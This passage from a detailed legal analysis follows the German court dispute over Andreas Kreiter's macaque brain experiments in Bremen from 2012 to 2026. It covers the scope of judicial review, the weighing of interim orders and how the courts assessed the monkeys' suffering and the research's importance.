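The Higher Administrative Court then heard and decided the case on 11 December 2012. Flade (2012), an observer who sympathised with the authority, described the hearing in *Berufungsverhandlung im Prozess gegen die Universität Bremen*. The files had grown to about 3,000 pages, and the summary of the facts alone took well over an hour.

The permit period in dispute had ended two weeks earlier, so the presiding judge suggested that Kreiter ask for a declaration instead of a permit. Both sides would benefit, since the next application would raise the same questions. The court therefore declared that the authority had been wrong to refuse the permit, but did not order it to issue one.

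The judges agreed with the lower court that the permit was a bound decision. At most, the authority had discretion over the conditions it attached. They disagreed with the lower court on how closely the authority and the courts may examine a researcher's case.

That dispute was about a phrase in section 8, which required the applicant to "set out with scientific reasons" that the experiment met the conditions. Raspé explains that parliament introduced this phrase in 1986 out of regard for research freedom, and meant to restrict the authority to a qualified plausibility review. The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with the issue in a 1994 case from Berlin. According to DRZE's *Procedural cycle, Berlin Administrative Court*, the authority there had refused a neurophysiologist's monkey experiments as ethically unacceptable, although it had approved similar ones before. Lawyers who favour the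 limited review rely on the Constitutional Court's decision.

The addition of animal protection to the Basic Law in 2002 reopened the question of whether the permit authority could scrutinise a researcher's scientific reasons for itself. A court in Giessen held in 2003 that it could, according to DRZE's *Proceedings before Giessen Administrative Court*, and Bremen wanted the same power.

The Higher Administrative Court gave Bremen part of what it wanted. Raspé reports that, under the ruling, the authority and the courts could carry out only a qualified plausibility review of conditions that concerned science, but had to review all other conditions in full.

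| Question | How closely the authority and the courts may check | Answer in Kreiter's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the experiment serve a lawful purpose? | Qualified plausibility review | Yes, and basic research ranks equally with other purposes |
| Is it indispensable for that purpose? | Qualified plausibility review | Yes |
| How important is the research? | Qualified plausibility review | Outstandingly important |
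| How much will the animals suffer? | Full review | Moderately at most |
| Does the importance justify the suffering? | Full review | Yes |

Suppose a researcher claims that no scanner can replace his electrodes. In a qualified plausibility review, the authority checks whether he has dealt with the known alternatives, whether his reasons meet scientific standards and whether they support his conclusion. If all three hold, it has to accept the claim, even if another specialist would judge the methods differently. In a full review, it could commission that specialist's opinion and follow it. The limited review still goes beyond checking that the form is complete, because a researcher who ignored an obvious alternative would fail it.

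The court saw no reason for such restraint about suffering. It also considered the final weighing a legal decision, because two constitutional interests were in conflict and resolving such conflicts is the courts' job. Under full review, the courts did not have to defer to the authority's assessment. The Bremen judges could therefore decide for themselves that the authority had rated the suffering too high, whereas in Zurich the health directorate's severity grade was upheld because it was defensible.

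The courts held that only the burden on the animals and the importance of the research could be weighed. The authority's references to the "social morality of the population" and a "clear change of values in society" were unlawful because the weighing follows strictly legal standards. According to Flade, the presiding judge said that Article 20a did not let in standards from outside the law. In 2010, the lower court had also reasoned that moral convictions in society are hard to determine and keep changing, and that an opinion poll cannot show that a decision is ethically right. It added that parliament can change the Act if values have changed.

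Under this argument, the Bremen politicians' resolution could not count as a reason in Kreiter's case, though they remained free to oppose the experiments and campaign for a stricter federal law. The restriction to two factors also meant that the monkeys' closeness to humans, which had been decisive in Zurich, could not count separately. It could still serve as evidence of what the monkeys feel, though the judges warned against humanising animals' needs.

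The outcome then depended mostly on the facts. Based on the material both sides had collected over the years, the court ruled out a considerable burden, so the stricter rule for lasting or recurring suffering did not apply. It found that the burden was moderate at most and concluded in a short passage that research of this rank justified it. The University of Bremen's *Macaque Experiments* quoted Kreiter as "not at all surprised" that the court had overruled the refusal.

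Even if the courts had been able to review every scientific question fully, they would probably have reached the same result, as long as they still found the burden on the animals moderate and did not rate research lower for being basic. Bremen had accepted the purpose of the research, the need for primates and the research's considerable importance. It disputed only whether that importance was outstanding, which mattered mainly if the burden was considerable.

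### What research freedom did in these rulings

The courts left the Animal Welfare Act intact, and none held that the Basic Law's protection of science was enough on its own to entitle Kreiter to experiment. Before 2002, lawyers had doubted whether the Act's limits on research were constitutional. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen held that the 2002 amendment to Article 20a had removed these doubts. The amendment thus left little basis for setting the limits aside and secured the permit requirement on which the authority relied.

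The courts interpreted the Act in light of research freedom, which was a main reason they read "may only if" as a duty to grant the permit. It was also why they read the phrase about scientific reasons as limiting the authority to a plausibility review of the experiments' purpose, necessity and importance. Because restrictions on this freedom need definite legal limits, the judges treated ethical justifiability as a proportionality test and excluded public morality from it.

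The equal rank of basic research follows more directly from the Act, which lists it among the lawful purposes, than from research freedom. Research freedom did not determine the finding about the monkeys' burden either, although critics object to how the court handled the remaining doubt. If the experts had convinced the judges that the burden was considerable, research freedom would not have guaranteed Kreiter a permit.

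Freedom of research affected the interim orders more directly. The judges weighed it against animal protection without first working through the conditions of the Act, and it helped decide the outcome.

### January 2014: the judgment becomes final

The Higher Administrative Court had not allowed a further appeal, so Bremen asked the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig to admit one. The federal judges refused on 20 January 2014, which made the 2012 judgment final. The University of Bremen's *Experiments Involving Macaque Monkeys* announced that the dispute over the 2008 application had irrevocably ended. According to Raspé, the permit for the experiments was renewed in autumn 2014 for another three years.

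When a court refuses to admit an appeal, the lower court's judgment stands, but the judges may explain their view of the law. Accounts of the explanation in this case differ, and *German Animal Welfare Act in breach with Directive 2010/63/EU*, an article in the journal *ALTEX*, gives the more drastic one. According to its summary, the court held that under the wording of both the old and the revised Act, authorities had no right to assess whether an experiment was ethically justified and had to approve any application that met all the formal requirements.

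This would go much further than the 2012 judgment, under which an authority could examine the animals' suffering in full and do the final weighing itself, subject to correction by a court. According to the *ALTEX* account, the authority lost both powers. An official who thought a researcher had badly underestimated the suffering could then do little if the application was formally in order.

The wording of the Act gives this version some support. Section 8 required scientific reasons for ethical justifiability as well as for purpose and necessity, and did not provide a stricter check for any of the three. The Higher Administrative Court had distinguished between them because of Article 20a. A court that followed the text more literally could have applied the limited review to all three, although even that would involve more than checking formalities.

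Raspé attributes less to the order. She cites it for the bound decision, which the revised Act makes explicit by providing that the permit "is to be granted" when the conditions are met. Writing two years after the order, she still treats the 2012 division between full and limited review as the standard that authorities and courts follow. The two accounts may differ because "no right to assess" can mean either that the authority may not examine the question at all or that a court can replace its answer. The judges had already established the second point in 2012, when they denied the authority a prerogative, meaning an assessment that courts must respect.

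### Who may judge what research is worth?

Raspé agrees with the Higher Administrative Court about suffering. She sees no reason why a researcher, often a biologist or doctor rather than a vet, should judge it better than a court-appointed veterinary expert. She also accepts full review of the final weighing, but thinks the court made that review worthless by restricting what may go into the weighing. If judges must largely accept the researcher's own account of an experiment's importance, they can weigh that importance against the animals' suffering but can't properly check it. In her view, this leaves animal protection as a "second-class" constitutional interest, although the 2002 amendment was meant to put it on an equal footing.

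Her criticism is strongest where the authority and the researcher disagree about the science. She argues that a specialist can easily make a convincing case that an experiment is necessary while leaving out some alternatives or failed attempts elsewhere, and that a plausibility review would not reveal the omission. She cites a remark in the 2012 judgment that neuroscientists work in international networks and divide up the tasks as a sign of possible duplication. This is weak evidence, because researchers who divide up tasks may be avoiding duplication. But her general point holds, since an authority that is only allowed to follow the applicant's reasoning is unlikely to discover what he has left out.

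She also objects to how the court established the importance of Kreiter's research. The judges relied on about 60 publications between 2000 and 2007, outside funding and a ranking in the top ten percent of neuroscience research groups. These facts show that the group had been successful, but they are weak evidence of the value of the particular experiment. The Zurich courts later refused a songbird project because the authorities had counted the merits of a whole research programme. By that standard, the Bremen court's evidence would have been too general.

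Raspé's other main objection is that limited review conflicts with EU Directive 2010/63, which requires a comprehensive and impartial evaluation of each project, independent of the people involved in the study. Raspé concludes that an authority cannot meet this requirement if it relies on the applicant's own account. Hildermann, who commented on the 2014 order, agrees and disputes that the 2012 reasoning still applies to the revised Act.

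Several months before the judgment, the Basel law professor Peters and Saskia Stucki had examined whether the draft of that Act complied with EU law and the Basic Law (Peters 2012). Six animal protection organisations had requested the opinion. Raspé counts Peters and Stucki among those who consider a mere plausibility review incompatible with the directive.

The objection is weaker against the 2012 judgment, because the court was ruling on the old Act, than against authorities and courts that continued to use the limited review afterwards. A plausibility review by an independent authority is impartial, but it is doubtful whether the authority has evaluated a project's benefit if it must accept any well-reasoned claim about it. The presiding judge in 2012 had expected neither the directive nor the new Act to make much difference.

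Defenders of the limited review worry that officials will decide which research is valuable. Raspé names Lindner, who wrote on research freedom and animal experiments in 2009, as an opponent of extending the authority's powers. The administrative court followed Lindner in its reading of ethical justifiability, under which the authority considers the burden of a particular experiment in relation to its purpose, not whether animal experiments as such are acceptable.

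In a comment on the 2012 judgment, Gärditz gives research freedom a relative priority over animal protection because it is an individual right, whereas Article 20a gives the state an abstract task. He also warns of a "total revision" of science in the name of animal protection, and points out that judges who review everything depend on experts whose assessments contain value judgments.

Raspé replies that this last risk exists whenever a court needs specialist knowledge, so it cannot justify shielding only one side. As for the feared revision, a refusal that does not serve the animals has no basis in Article 20a and would therefore fail in court. She does not think the possibility of abuse should rule out a full weighing from the start.

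The events in Bremen support the defenders' case better than their abstract arguments do. Parliament announced the end of the experiments before Kreiter had applied, the authority then looked for legal reasons, and it began to question the importance of his research only once the case was in court. If the authority had had full power to judge that importance, it would have had one more way to reach a result the politicians had already chosen. But officials need not make the judgment alone, since courts could appoint independent scientists to assess a project's value, much as they appoint vets to assess suffering. The judges in 2012 already relied, in effect, on other scientists' opinions through publications, grants and rankings, but these opinions concerned the group's record more than the experiment.

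Raspé is less persuasive on public morality. She agrees that interests unrelated to animals have no place in the weighing, but argues that moral views are part of the idea of ethical animal protection because a change in those views brought animal protection into the Basic Law. But parliament debated that amendment and passed it with the majority needed to change the constitution. If an authority could act on its own impression of public opinion, the same experiment might be lawful in one German state and unlawful in another under the same federal Act.

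On the scope of review, parliament did change the Act in 2021.

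## Why did Bremen refuse again in 2023, and why could the experiments continue?

A 2021 change in federal law allowed Bremen's health authority to judge the importance of Kreiter's research for itself. The authority rated that importance as low and the monkeys' suffering as severe, and refused his next permit. The experiments continued because the administrative court found no usable evidence for either rating. The judges could not predict who would win the main case, so they compared the possible damage and decided, in 2024 and again in 2026, that wrongly stopping the research would be worse than wrongly allowing it.

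### What parliament changed in 2021

The limited review of 2012 depended on the requirement that an applicant "set out with scientific reasons" that an experiment met the conditions. Parliament kept this phrase when it revised the Animal Welfare Act in 2013.

Article 38 of EU Directive 2010/63, by contrast, requires the project itself to be justified from a scientific or educational point of view. The European Commission objected to the German phrase in infringement procedure 2018/2207, the kind of case it brings when a member state has not properly written EU law into national law. The federal parliament responded by adopting the directive's wording in an amending Act of 18 June 2021, in force since 26 June, to leave no doubt that Germany had implemented the directive in full.

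The old wording concerned what the applicant presents, but under the new wording the conditions must in fact be met. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2024) concluded that the authority must now assess a project's importance itself, and that a court can fully review this assessment. If a researcher writes that his findings on attention will help doctors understand epilepsy, the authority can now ask a specialist and refuse the permit if the specialist thinks the connection is remote. If the researcher sues, the judges can appoint another specialist and disagree with the authority.

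The amendment thus gave the authority more power over applicants, but courts could still fully review its decisions. The judges relied on the Federal Administrative Court's order of January 2014. By their account, that court required full judicial review of official decisions unless a statute clearly gives the authority the final say, and found no reason for such an exception in section 8. This supports the milder of the two readings of the 2014 order, under which officials may assess whether an experiment is ethically justifiable, but a court can replace their assessment with its own.

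The judges held that full review did not make the permit discretionary or lower the rank of basic research, and that they must still respect the way science works. They said an assessment of importance has to cover the conceivable uses of the knowledge, how much those uses matter, how much the project contributes to them, what it has found so far and how long a practical use might take. If the project is already running, the assessment must also consider its publications, citations and grants, as well as the researcher's reputation.

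The court had become stricter in one respect since 2010, when it wrote that parliament gave high-quality basic research a cultural value of its own. In 2024 it held that nobody may experiment on animals for the sake of knowledge alone, because the directive requires that the results ultimately be capable of benefiting people, animals or the environment. Without such a possible benefit, the judges saw no way to weigh the research at all. Kreiter met the requirement because he described his work as a basis for medical technology, and the court did not ask him to show that a treatment was near.

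### A permit extended under pressure

The parties were back in court within months of the amendment. Kreiter had applied to extend his permit, but the authority had not decided, so he asked for an interim order in 2021. The administrative court granted it on 3 February 2022. According to the University of Bremen, the judges found that the health senator had "knowingly and unlawfully delayed" her decision and had not explained in detail why the project lacked scientific justification. They also thought she had given no credit to the research findings of the preceding years.

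The 2022 order also settled what counts as an alternative method. The authority has to show that the method could answer the researcher's own question, and may not simply point to research on a different question.

*Zur Genehmigungsfähigkeit der Hirnforschung an nicht-menschlichen Primaten*, a paper by Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a German doctors' group that campaigns against animal experiments, states that this decision allowed the work until 30 November 2022. The authority issued a permit on 22 February 2022 and extended it by a year that November.

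Bremen used the year to prepare for the next application. An authority has only 40 working days to decide on an animal experiment, or 55 if it extends the period, so it can hardly commission and evaluate several expert reports after the application arrives. The authority therefore ordered some of them in advance. Kreiter complained that reports written before his application could not be used to judge it, and that the authority had wanted to end his experiments from the start. The court rejected the first complaint, at least for the state animal protection commissioner's report on the monkeys' burden, because the new project closely resembled the old one and would use the same animals.

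### The refusal of November 2023

On 14 August 2023 Kreiter applied for a five-year permit, from 1 December 2023 to 30 November 2028. He wanted to keep the 17 macaques he then had and add ten. His main hypothesis was that nerve cells form temporary networks by synchronising their rhythms, and that the brain uses these networks to pass on the information a task requires. A second part of the project would record signals from outside the cerebral cortex.

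The university's animal welfare officer supported the application. On 27 September, before the animal experiments commission had given its advice, the authority told Kreiter that it intended to refuse. The commission recommended a permit on 17 October, and three days later the federal institute that advises on alternatives to animal experiments reported that no alternative existed for this project. The authority refused the application on 13 November.

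| Date | Step | Docket number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2022 | Interim order on the extension | 5 V 2285/21 |
| 13 November 2023 | Second refusal | |
| 24 November 2023 | Court tells the authority to tolerate the experiments for now | 5 V 2729/23 |
| 17 April 2024 | Interim order | 5 V 2729/23 |
| 21 May 2025 | Authority rejects Kreiter's objection | |
| 4 June 2025 | Kreiter sues for the permit | 5 K 1669/25 |
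| 15 September 2025 | Court extends the permission while it considers a new request | 5 V 3101/25 |
| 2 March 2026 | Interim order | 5 V 3101/25 |

The authority accepted that no other method could directly replace Kreiter's, but argued that results from animals are hard to apply to people, so his experiments would add little to what could be learned with other methods. It weighed this small gain against a burden on the monkeys it called severe to very severe.

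It also set a general standard that basic research had to be likely to lead to a clinical use in the near future. In a long-running experiment, even a moderate burden would be acceptable only if the results had been used in clinical studies or had contributed to new therapies. This standard would have made each further permit harder to obtain for a project as old as Kreiter's.

The court found no basis for the standard in the Animal Welfare Act or the directive. Researchers usually cannot name a concrete use for basic research beforehand, yet parliament had made such research a lawful purpose of equal rank. The likely time to a practical use is one factor to weigh, but the authority had made it a fixed condition. Experience with a long project is still relevant, since the judges wanted to know what this one had found so far. A researcher with few results after 25 years would have a weak case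 under their approach too.

The authority had again cited a change in social values, an argument that the Higher Administrative Court had rejected in 2012. The administrative court rejected it too and asked whose values would count, since opinions may differ between a region, a country, Europe and the world. It added that parliament had not banned basic research on primates despite the opinion polls the authority cited.

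Two further objections concerned how the monkeys live. The directive's housing rules require that animals always have clean drinking water, but Kreiter restricts the monkeys' access to it. The court answered that the rules allow exceptions where an experiment needs them. It counted the restriction as part of the experiment and therefore as part of the burden on the animals. If the research justifies that burden, the authority cannot use the housing rules as a separate reason to refuse the permit.

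The authority also argued that an enclosure with the minimum floor area of two square metres and a height of 1.8 metres cannot replace a macaque's natural habitat. The judges doubted that a researcher has to exceed the legal minimum unless the experiment itself creates special needs, and they had seen no evidence that it did.

These answers settled the authority's additional legal arguments but not its central claim that the experiments caused severe suffering for a small benefit. The court could not decide that claim in interim proceedings because it doubted one expert's impartiality and found the other reports on burden and importance inadequate or missing. The authority had not commissioned an expert report on the importance of the research, although it had reopened the question because it now had the power to examine that importance.

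### Allow or stop?

An applicant for an interim order must normally show that they probably have the right they claim and that the matter is urgent. But if waiting could cause serious damage that a later victory would not repair, and the court cannot clarify the facts in time, it instead weighs the consequences of granting or refusing the order. The judges derive this exception from Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees effective protection by the courts.

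The judges had little time to consider the case when the permit expired. On 24 November 2023, eleven days after the refusal, they ordered the authority to tolerate the experiments until they could rule on Kreiter's request. The German Animal Welfare Federation was appalled that the experiments could continue after the authority had examined and rejected them.

The order of 17 April 2024 contains the full weighing. The court had two choices, and the main case could end in two ways:

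| | Main case: Kreiter was entitled to the permit | Main case: the refusal was lawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Court allows the experiments** | He does research to which he had a right, and the monkeys bear a burden that the law accepts | The monkeys bear a burden that nothing justified, and no judgment can undo it |
| **Court stops the experiments** | The research suffers lasting damage although it was lawful | The monkeys are spared, and Kreiter loses nothing to which he had a right |

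Of the four outcomes, the court compared the two that contain a mistake: the unjustified burden (top right) and the damaged research (bottom left).

The logic can be written in notation, though the judges used none. Let *p* be the probability that Kreiter is entitled to the permit, *R* the damage from wrongly stopping him and *A* the damage from wrongly letting him continue. The expected damage is then *p* × *R* if the court stops the experiments and (1 − *p*) × *A* if it allows them. If the court has no idea who will win, it can treat both outcomes as equally likely and compare only *R* and *A*. If it considers *R* much larger than *A*, letting the experiments continue can be the better choice even if Kreiter will probably lose.

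To show that *R* was large, Kreiter again pointed to the training, funding and staff he would lose in a long interruption. He also explained that without regular recordings, tissue changes would make the recording sites unusable, and surgery usually could not repair them. He would then lose the work on the affected monkey, including the measurements already made, and would need a new animal.

The authority replied that a project that had run for decades was unlikely to produce an important finding in the few months before the decision on his objection. It also pointed out that the experiments already included regular breaks. The court considered the first point irrelevant, because the damage would come from the interruption, not from missing a discovery in those months. It added that the damage would grow the longer the objection procedure took, and that only the authority controlled how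 long that was.

The judges accepted that the monkeys' suffering would also be irreversible, but they gave it less weight for two reasons. First, the Higher Administrative Court had rated the burden as moderate at most in 2012, and the authority had not produced sound evidence for a higher rating. Second, most of the monkeys had already had their head operations, so stopping the experiments could no longer spare them that part of the burden.

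The second reason has limits, because the animals would still face sessions in the chair with restricted fluid, and the order did not forbid further operations on them. One could also object that this reasoning lets earlier harm make later harm easier to permit. But an interim order can affect only what happens afterwards, so the court was right to leave past operations out of the comparison. Stopping the experiments might not have spared animals in the end either, because if Kreiter had later won, he would have had to replace the monkeys whose recording sites had become useless.

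The first reason shows that the court did not treat the outcome of the main case as completely open. It used the 2012 findings to estimate the burden, and it noted that the authority had not seriously questioned whether the project deserved a permit. In the notation above, this lowers *A* and raises *p*. That is reasonable where an authority has lost a long lawsuit over much the same experiment. It would be harder to defend if the old findings still stood only because nobody had examined the monkeys properly since.

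### Sixteen monkeys in use and ten new ones

The court allowed Kreiter to acquire new monkeys, accustom them to the laboratory, train them and examine them without invasive methods, but not to operate on them to prepare them for the recordings. The restriction covered all ten additional macaques in his application. By the time of the second order, the group already in use had shrunk from 17 to 16.

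The same comparison leads to a different result for the new animals, because delay would do less damage to the research and spare the animals more of the burden. A monkey that has never taken part in the experiment has no recording site to lose, no data series to interrupt and no learned task to forget. It also still has the entire burden ahead of it, including the operations on its skull.

Kreiter explained that some of his monkeys were old and would soon have to leave the experiment because of illness, and that replacements were not always available. The court treated training and surgery separately. New animals need six to twelve months of acclimatisation and training before he can use them. The judges expected the authority to decide on his objection within that time, so he would lose nothing by training the monkeys first and operating later.

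He objected that this would be bad for the animals too, because their training would be wasted if he lost the case. The judges replied that anyone who acts on a provisional permission takes that risk. An animal trained in vain would have spent months in a laboratory but would not have had a bolt or a recording cylinder implanted in its skull.

The timetable did not hold, because the authority did not reject the objection until 21 May 2025, 13 months after the order and 18 months after Kreiter had filed the objection. He could have asked the judges to change the order if the authority delayed unreasonably. In March 2026 the court kept the ban on surgery because he had presented nothing new on this point, although its original argument had become weaker. By then, any monkey acquired soon after the first order could have finished its training.

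### The authority tries again

Before rejecting the objection, the authority tried to fill the gaps the court had found. It obtained a more detailed report on the burden on the monkeys, a pathologist's report on five animals that had died and, for the first time in this dispute, a report on the importance of the research. It also asked permit authorities elsewhere how they assess such experiments.

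The Bremen authority concluded that the burden on the animals was severe and the importance of the research low to medium at best. It was no longer convinced by the expert who had called the project outstanding in 2011, and it thought the field had moved on since then. It considered it unlikely that Kreiter would still achieve significant results before he retired. It also thought that the Higher Administrative Court's 2012 findings no longer carried weight, partly because Germany had not yet implemented the directive when the court made them.

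Kreiter sued for the permit on 4 June 2025 and asked for another interim order on 1 September. After a stopgap decision that month, the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen granted the interim order on 2 March 2026. The court still could not decide whether the burden was more than moderate or how important the research was, because it found the new reports insufficient too, so it weighed the consequences again and reached the same result.

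The authority had also tried to make the weighing unnecessary by relying on section 25 of the ordinance on animal experiments, which requires an experiment to be of outstanding importance if it causes lasting or recurring "considerable" pain or suffering. If the suffering lasts and nobody can relieve it, the experiment also needs special permission. The authority read "considerable" as anything more than trivial, which would include moderate suffering. On that reading, Kreiter's project would have had to be of outstanding importance even if his own rating of the burden was correct.

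The judges disagreed because part of section 25 implements Article 15(2) of the directive, which covers severe pain, suffering or fear that is long-lasting and cannot be relieved. An experiment can be graded severe because it causes long-lasting moderate suffering, but such suffering does not fall under that article. The court concluded that "considerable" must have the same meaning throughout section 25. The authority had pointed to the criminal offence of cruelty to animals, which uses the same word. The judges doubted that the word set such a low threshold even there, and saw no need to interpret it the same way in a criminal provision and a permit rule.

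If an expert in the main case finds that years of moderate burdens add up to the severe grade, the authority can give that grade great weight. But the finding would not by itself trigger the requirement of outstanding importance.

The authority also relied on the Swiss Bundesgericht's judgment on the learning project. It argued that the Swiss courts had accepted a high severity grade under law that closely resembles Germany's, even though the Zurich monkeys would have had more generous access to water. The Bremen judges replied that the Swiss courts had only accepted the health directorate's grade without determining it themselves, and that Zurich's commission had advised against the experiment. The reply is convincing, because under German law the court has to determine whether a grade is correct.

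The new order allows the experiments until five months after the court serves its judgment in the main case, unless the refusal becomes final earlier. Either side could appeal to the Higher Administrative Court within two weeks. Press reports from early December 2026 mention neither an appeal nor a judgment in the main case. By then Kreiter had worked without the requested permit for three of the five years his application covered.

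Each provisional decision that lets the experiments continue also strengthens the case for the next one, because the team collects more data, trains more animals and hires staff, all of which another interruption would put at risk. The authority can end this pattern only with evidence good enough for a judgment on the merits.

### Full review can also support a refusal

Despite Bremen's difficulties, authorities can win under full review. In August 2026 a ruling in Cologne upheld the refusal of an experiment that would have surgically joined mice. A Berlin ruling of November 2026 on an experiment with 472 mice had a different outcome. The power to examine a project's scientific importance can therefore help an authority that has a well-supported case against a particular experiment, but an applicant can use the same review to expose a weak case.

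### The post will change when Kreiter retires

The science ministry, not the health authority, eventually announced when the experiments would stop. Holger Fricke, a member of the Bremen parliament, had asked about the university's plans for Kreiter's succession. Schirrmeister reports that Fricke belongs to a group that split from the right-wing populist party Bürger in Wut, and that the science senator, Henrike Müller of the Greens, answered him in a report to parliament's science committee.

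The ministry announced the plan on 2 December 2026. According to *Nach jahrelanger Kritik*, an AFP report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, the current work is to end in 2028, or at the latest when the professorship expires in March 2030. The university is still discussing the future direction of the post, but it will not include research on monkeys. Müller welcomed the prospect of an end and said research freedom stands in contrast to the animal protection required by the Basic Law.

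The earlier date fits Kreiter's application, which covers the period up to 30 November 2028. The later date allows for work until he retires, but he would need another permit or court order for any experiments after November 2028.

The plan lets Bremen end the experiments without proving that they are ethically unjustifiable, the requirement that defeated its earlier attempts, because the Animal Welfare Act does not oblige a university to fill a vacant chair with someone who experiments on macaques. The experiments would end about twenty years after 2008, the deadline that the city's parliament wanted.

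## How did the courts establish what the monkeys suffer and what the research is worth?

The courts have not fully established either. In 2012 the Higher Administrative Court rated the burden on Kreiter's monkeys as moderate at most and his research as at least highly important. Since 2024 the administrative court has assumed that the burden is at least moderate, because EU law classes opening the skull that way. It could not tell whether the burden is severe, or how important the research still is, because most of the expert reports Bremen's health authority commissioned were inconclusive or had serious faults.

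### What counts as evidence of suffering

A vet has to infer how a macaque feels from its body and behaviour. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen considers physical findings but gives particular weight to whether the animal behaves normally for its species. A monkey that keeps repeating the same pointless movement, sits apathetically or tries to escape from its keepers may be suffering.

For animals closely related to humans, the court also allows a comparison with how a person would react, but it warns against treating animal needs as human ones. Raspé would rely more on this comparison. She argues that people assume someone who cannot speak is hurt by the same things that would hurt them, and she sees no reason to think differently about thirst and a fixed head in a closely related animal. Her argument makes it likely that the monkeys suffer to some degree, but Kreiter himself accepts a moderate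 rating. The comparison helps little in choosing between moderate and severe, because no person has spent years doing such work after months of gradual training.

The court considers housing, training and the skill of the staff as well as the hours the monkeys spend in the chair, because all of these affect how hard an experiment is on an animal. The monkeys also live with the laboratory's conditions on days without recordings. Experts may use records from earlier experiments too. In projects with primates, the authority must review afterwards how much harm the animals suffered.

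The court held that a monkey's treatment before it came to Bremen does not normally count towards the burden of the experiments. Kreiter gets his animals from the German Primate Centre in Göttingen, the only German institution that breeds primates for academic research. One of the authority's experts gave great weight to the early separation of young monkeys from their mothers and rated their lives before Bremen as a severe burden. The judges said that breeders and suppliers are responsible for that period under their own rules. The authority also argued that an animal with a bad early life suffers more in the experiment. The court held that such cases are already covered by the rule on removing monkeys that cope much worse than the others.

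### From "at most moderate" to "at least moderate"

In 2012 the Higher Administrative Court relied mainly on one expert's report. In the passages Raspé quotes from the judgment, the judges noted that experts had found no signs of considerable or severe burden and no indication that the experiments had caused harmful changes in the animals. She adds that the court did not commission its own report.

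Neither the judges nor that expert used the examples in the EU directive, which Germany had not yet implemented. In 2024 the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen concluded from the directive's entry on opening the skull that a single such operation could justify a moderate rating. In 2026 it expressly departed from the 2012 assessment and found that the burden was at least moderate.

The court took the new minimum from a list that grades procedures by type, not from any new observation of the monkeys, so it would apply even to a monkey that recovered quickly and seemed content. The judges also thought that repeated head surgery, several burdens adding up or newer veterinary knowledge might justify a higher grade. In a press statement on the second order, the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026) said that the evidence so far did not support a rating above moderate. Moderate is therefore the working assumption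 until the main case, which could raise the rating but is unlikely to lower it.

### Points for each stressor

The health authority's main evidence for a severe burden came from Bremen's state animal protection commissioner, a vet. She examined Kreiter's data on 20 macaques from earlier experiments, especially their veterinary records, and scored each source of stress: restricted water, operations, work in the chair with the head fixed, and other anaesthesia and blood sampling.

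She took the highest of these scores as the base and added points for accumulation, for example if a monkey had several operations or its water was restricted throughout the working periods. She also added points for lasting conditions, such as a protruding head holder and recording chamber or changes to the scalp. A total of 1 to 2.5 points meant a mild burden, 3 to 6.5 a moderate one, and 7 or more a severe one. She concluded that the cumulative burden on the animals as a whole was severe.

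The following example is invented and uses none of her actual scores. It shows the same monkey with larger and smaller additions for accumulation.

| | Larger additions | Smaller additions |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on the skull | 5 | 5 |
| Restricted water | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Chair with the head fixed | 4 | 4 |
| Other anaesthesia and blood sampling | 2 | 2 |
| **Base (highest single score)** | **5** | **5** |
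| Added for repeated operations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Added for continuous water restriction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Added for head holder and chamber | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **7.5 (severe)** | **6.5 (moderate)** |

None of the invented monkey's burdens is severe by itself. Whether the total is severe depends on two half points, so an expert using this method has to explain why an extra operation adds one point rather than half a point.

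One of the court's main objections in 2024 was that the commissioner had not justified her assessment. She had not explained the standard behind the individual scores or why scores from 7 upward counted as severe. The judges accepted that several burdens together may be worse than the worst of them alone, but they found no scientific explanation for her way of combining them. They also noted that, by her own account, scientists in Germany class the method as a whole as moderate and permit authorities accept this. She had not explained why she disagreed with them or with the Higher Administrative Court.

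The commissioner wrote a more detailed report in December 2024 and a further statement in September 2025. By then she had published her method, the CSA score, in the peer-reviewed journal *Discover Animals* and presented it at several specialist conferences. The court did not doubt that the method could contribute to research on cumulative burdens. But the Animal Welfare Act requires decisions to follow the current state of scientific knowledge, which the judges took to mean what the great majority of specialists in the field accept. A published article and conference talks did not show that her method had gained that acceptance.

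This is a demanding standard for a new method. The commissioner argued that the established scoring systems record an animal's burden at one point during an experiment, and that no suitable tool had existed for adding up burdens over many years. The judges saw some tension between this claim and her references to "established" systems. But the two are compatible, because a vet can have a recognised way to score a monkey's burden on one day without having one for combining the scores from a thousand days. The court's stronger objection was that her report gave no proper overview of the methods specialists discuss. Without one, the judges could not tell whether she had passed over a recognised method or none existed.

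They also questioned two steps. One was the weighted addition of operations, which she had borrowed from the German rules for determining a person's degree of disability. Under those rules, an additional impairment can raise the overall degree only if the person has both impairments at the same time. Someone with a damaged knee and poor hearing lives with both every day, whereas a monkey that had operations in two different years did not go through them together. This objection is convincing for the operations but would be weaker for thirst, the chair and the head holder, which a monkey experiences together on every working day.

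The commissioner also argued that three moderate burdens add up to a severe one, citing a leaflet from GV-SOLAS, a society for laboratory animal science. But the commissioner had scored procedures, while the leaflet is for scoring symptoms that an observer sees in the animal's nutrition, grooming, breathing and behaviour in the group.

The NC3Rs' *General welfare assessment score sheet* (2022), a British template, scores a macaque's symptoms. The animal gets 1 point for a minor depression or an exaggerated response, 2 for a moderate change in expected behaviour, and 3 if it reacts violently or is very weak. Multiple scores of 3 add extra points. A total of up to 4 is normal, 10 to 14 indicates suffering that staff should relieve, and from 15 they should consider putting the animal down. The sheet can therefore give two monkeys different scores after the same operation, whereas the commissioner's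 method gives them the same score however well each recovers.

A symptom sheet may miss suffering that a monkey does not show or that has passed before the vet arrives. A score for procedures covers the whole period, but whoever sets it has to assume how bad each procedure is for the animal, which is the point in dispute.

The court held that the commissioner's office did not disqualify her, because an authority may use its own specialists and a commissioner who represents animal protection is still bound by a law that permits some experiments. However, in October 2023 she had also given the authority arguments for refusing the permit. The judges thought this could cast doubt on her impartiality but did not decide the question, because her report had not convinced them anyway.

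### The observer and the five heads

Only one of the authority's recent reports on the burden relied on watching the monkeys. In it, a biologist and primate researcher who had visited the laboratory rated the burden as severe. The court refused to use any of the report because of her work for an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments.

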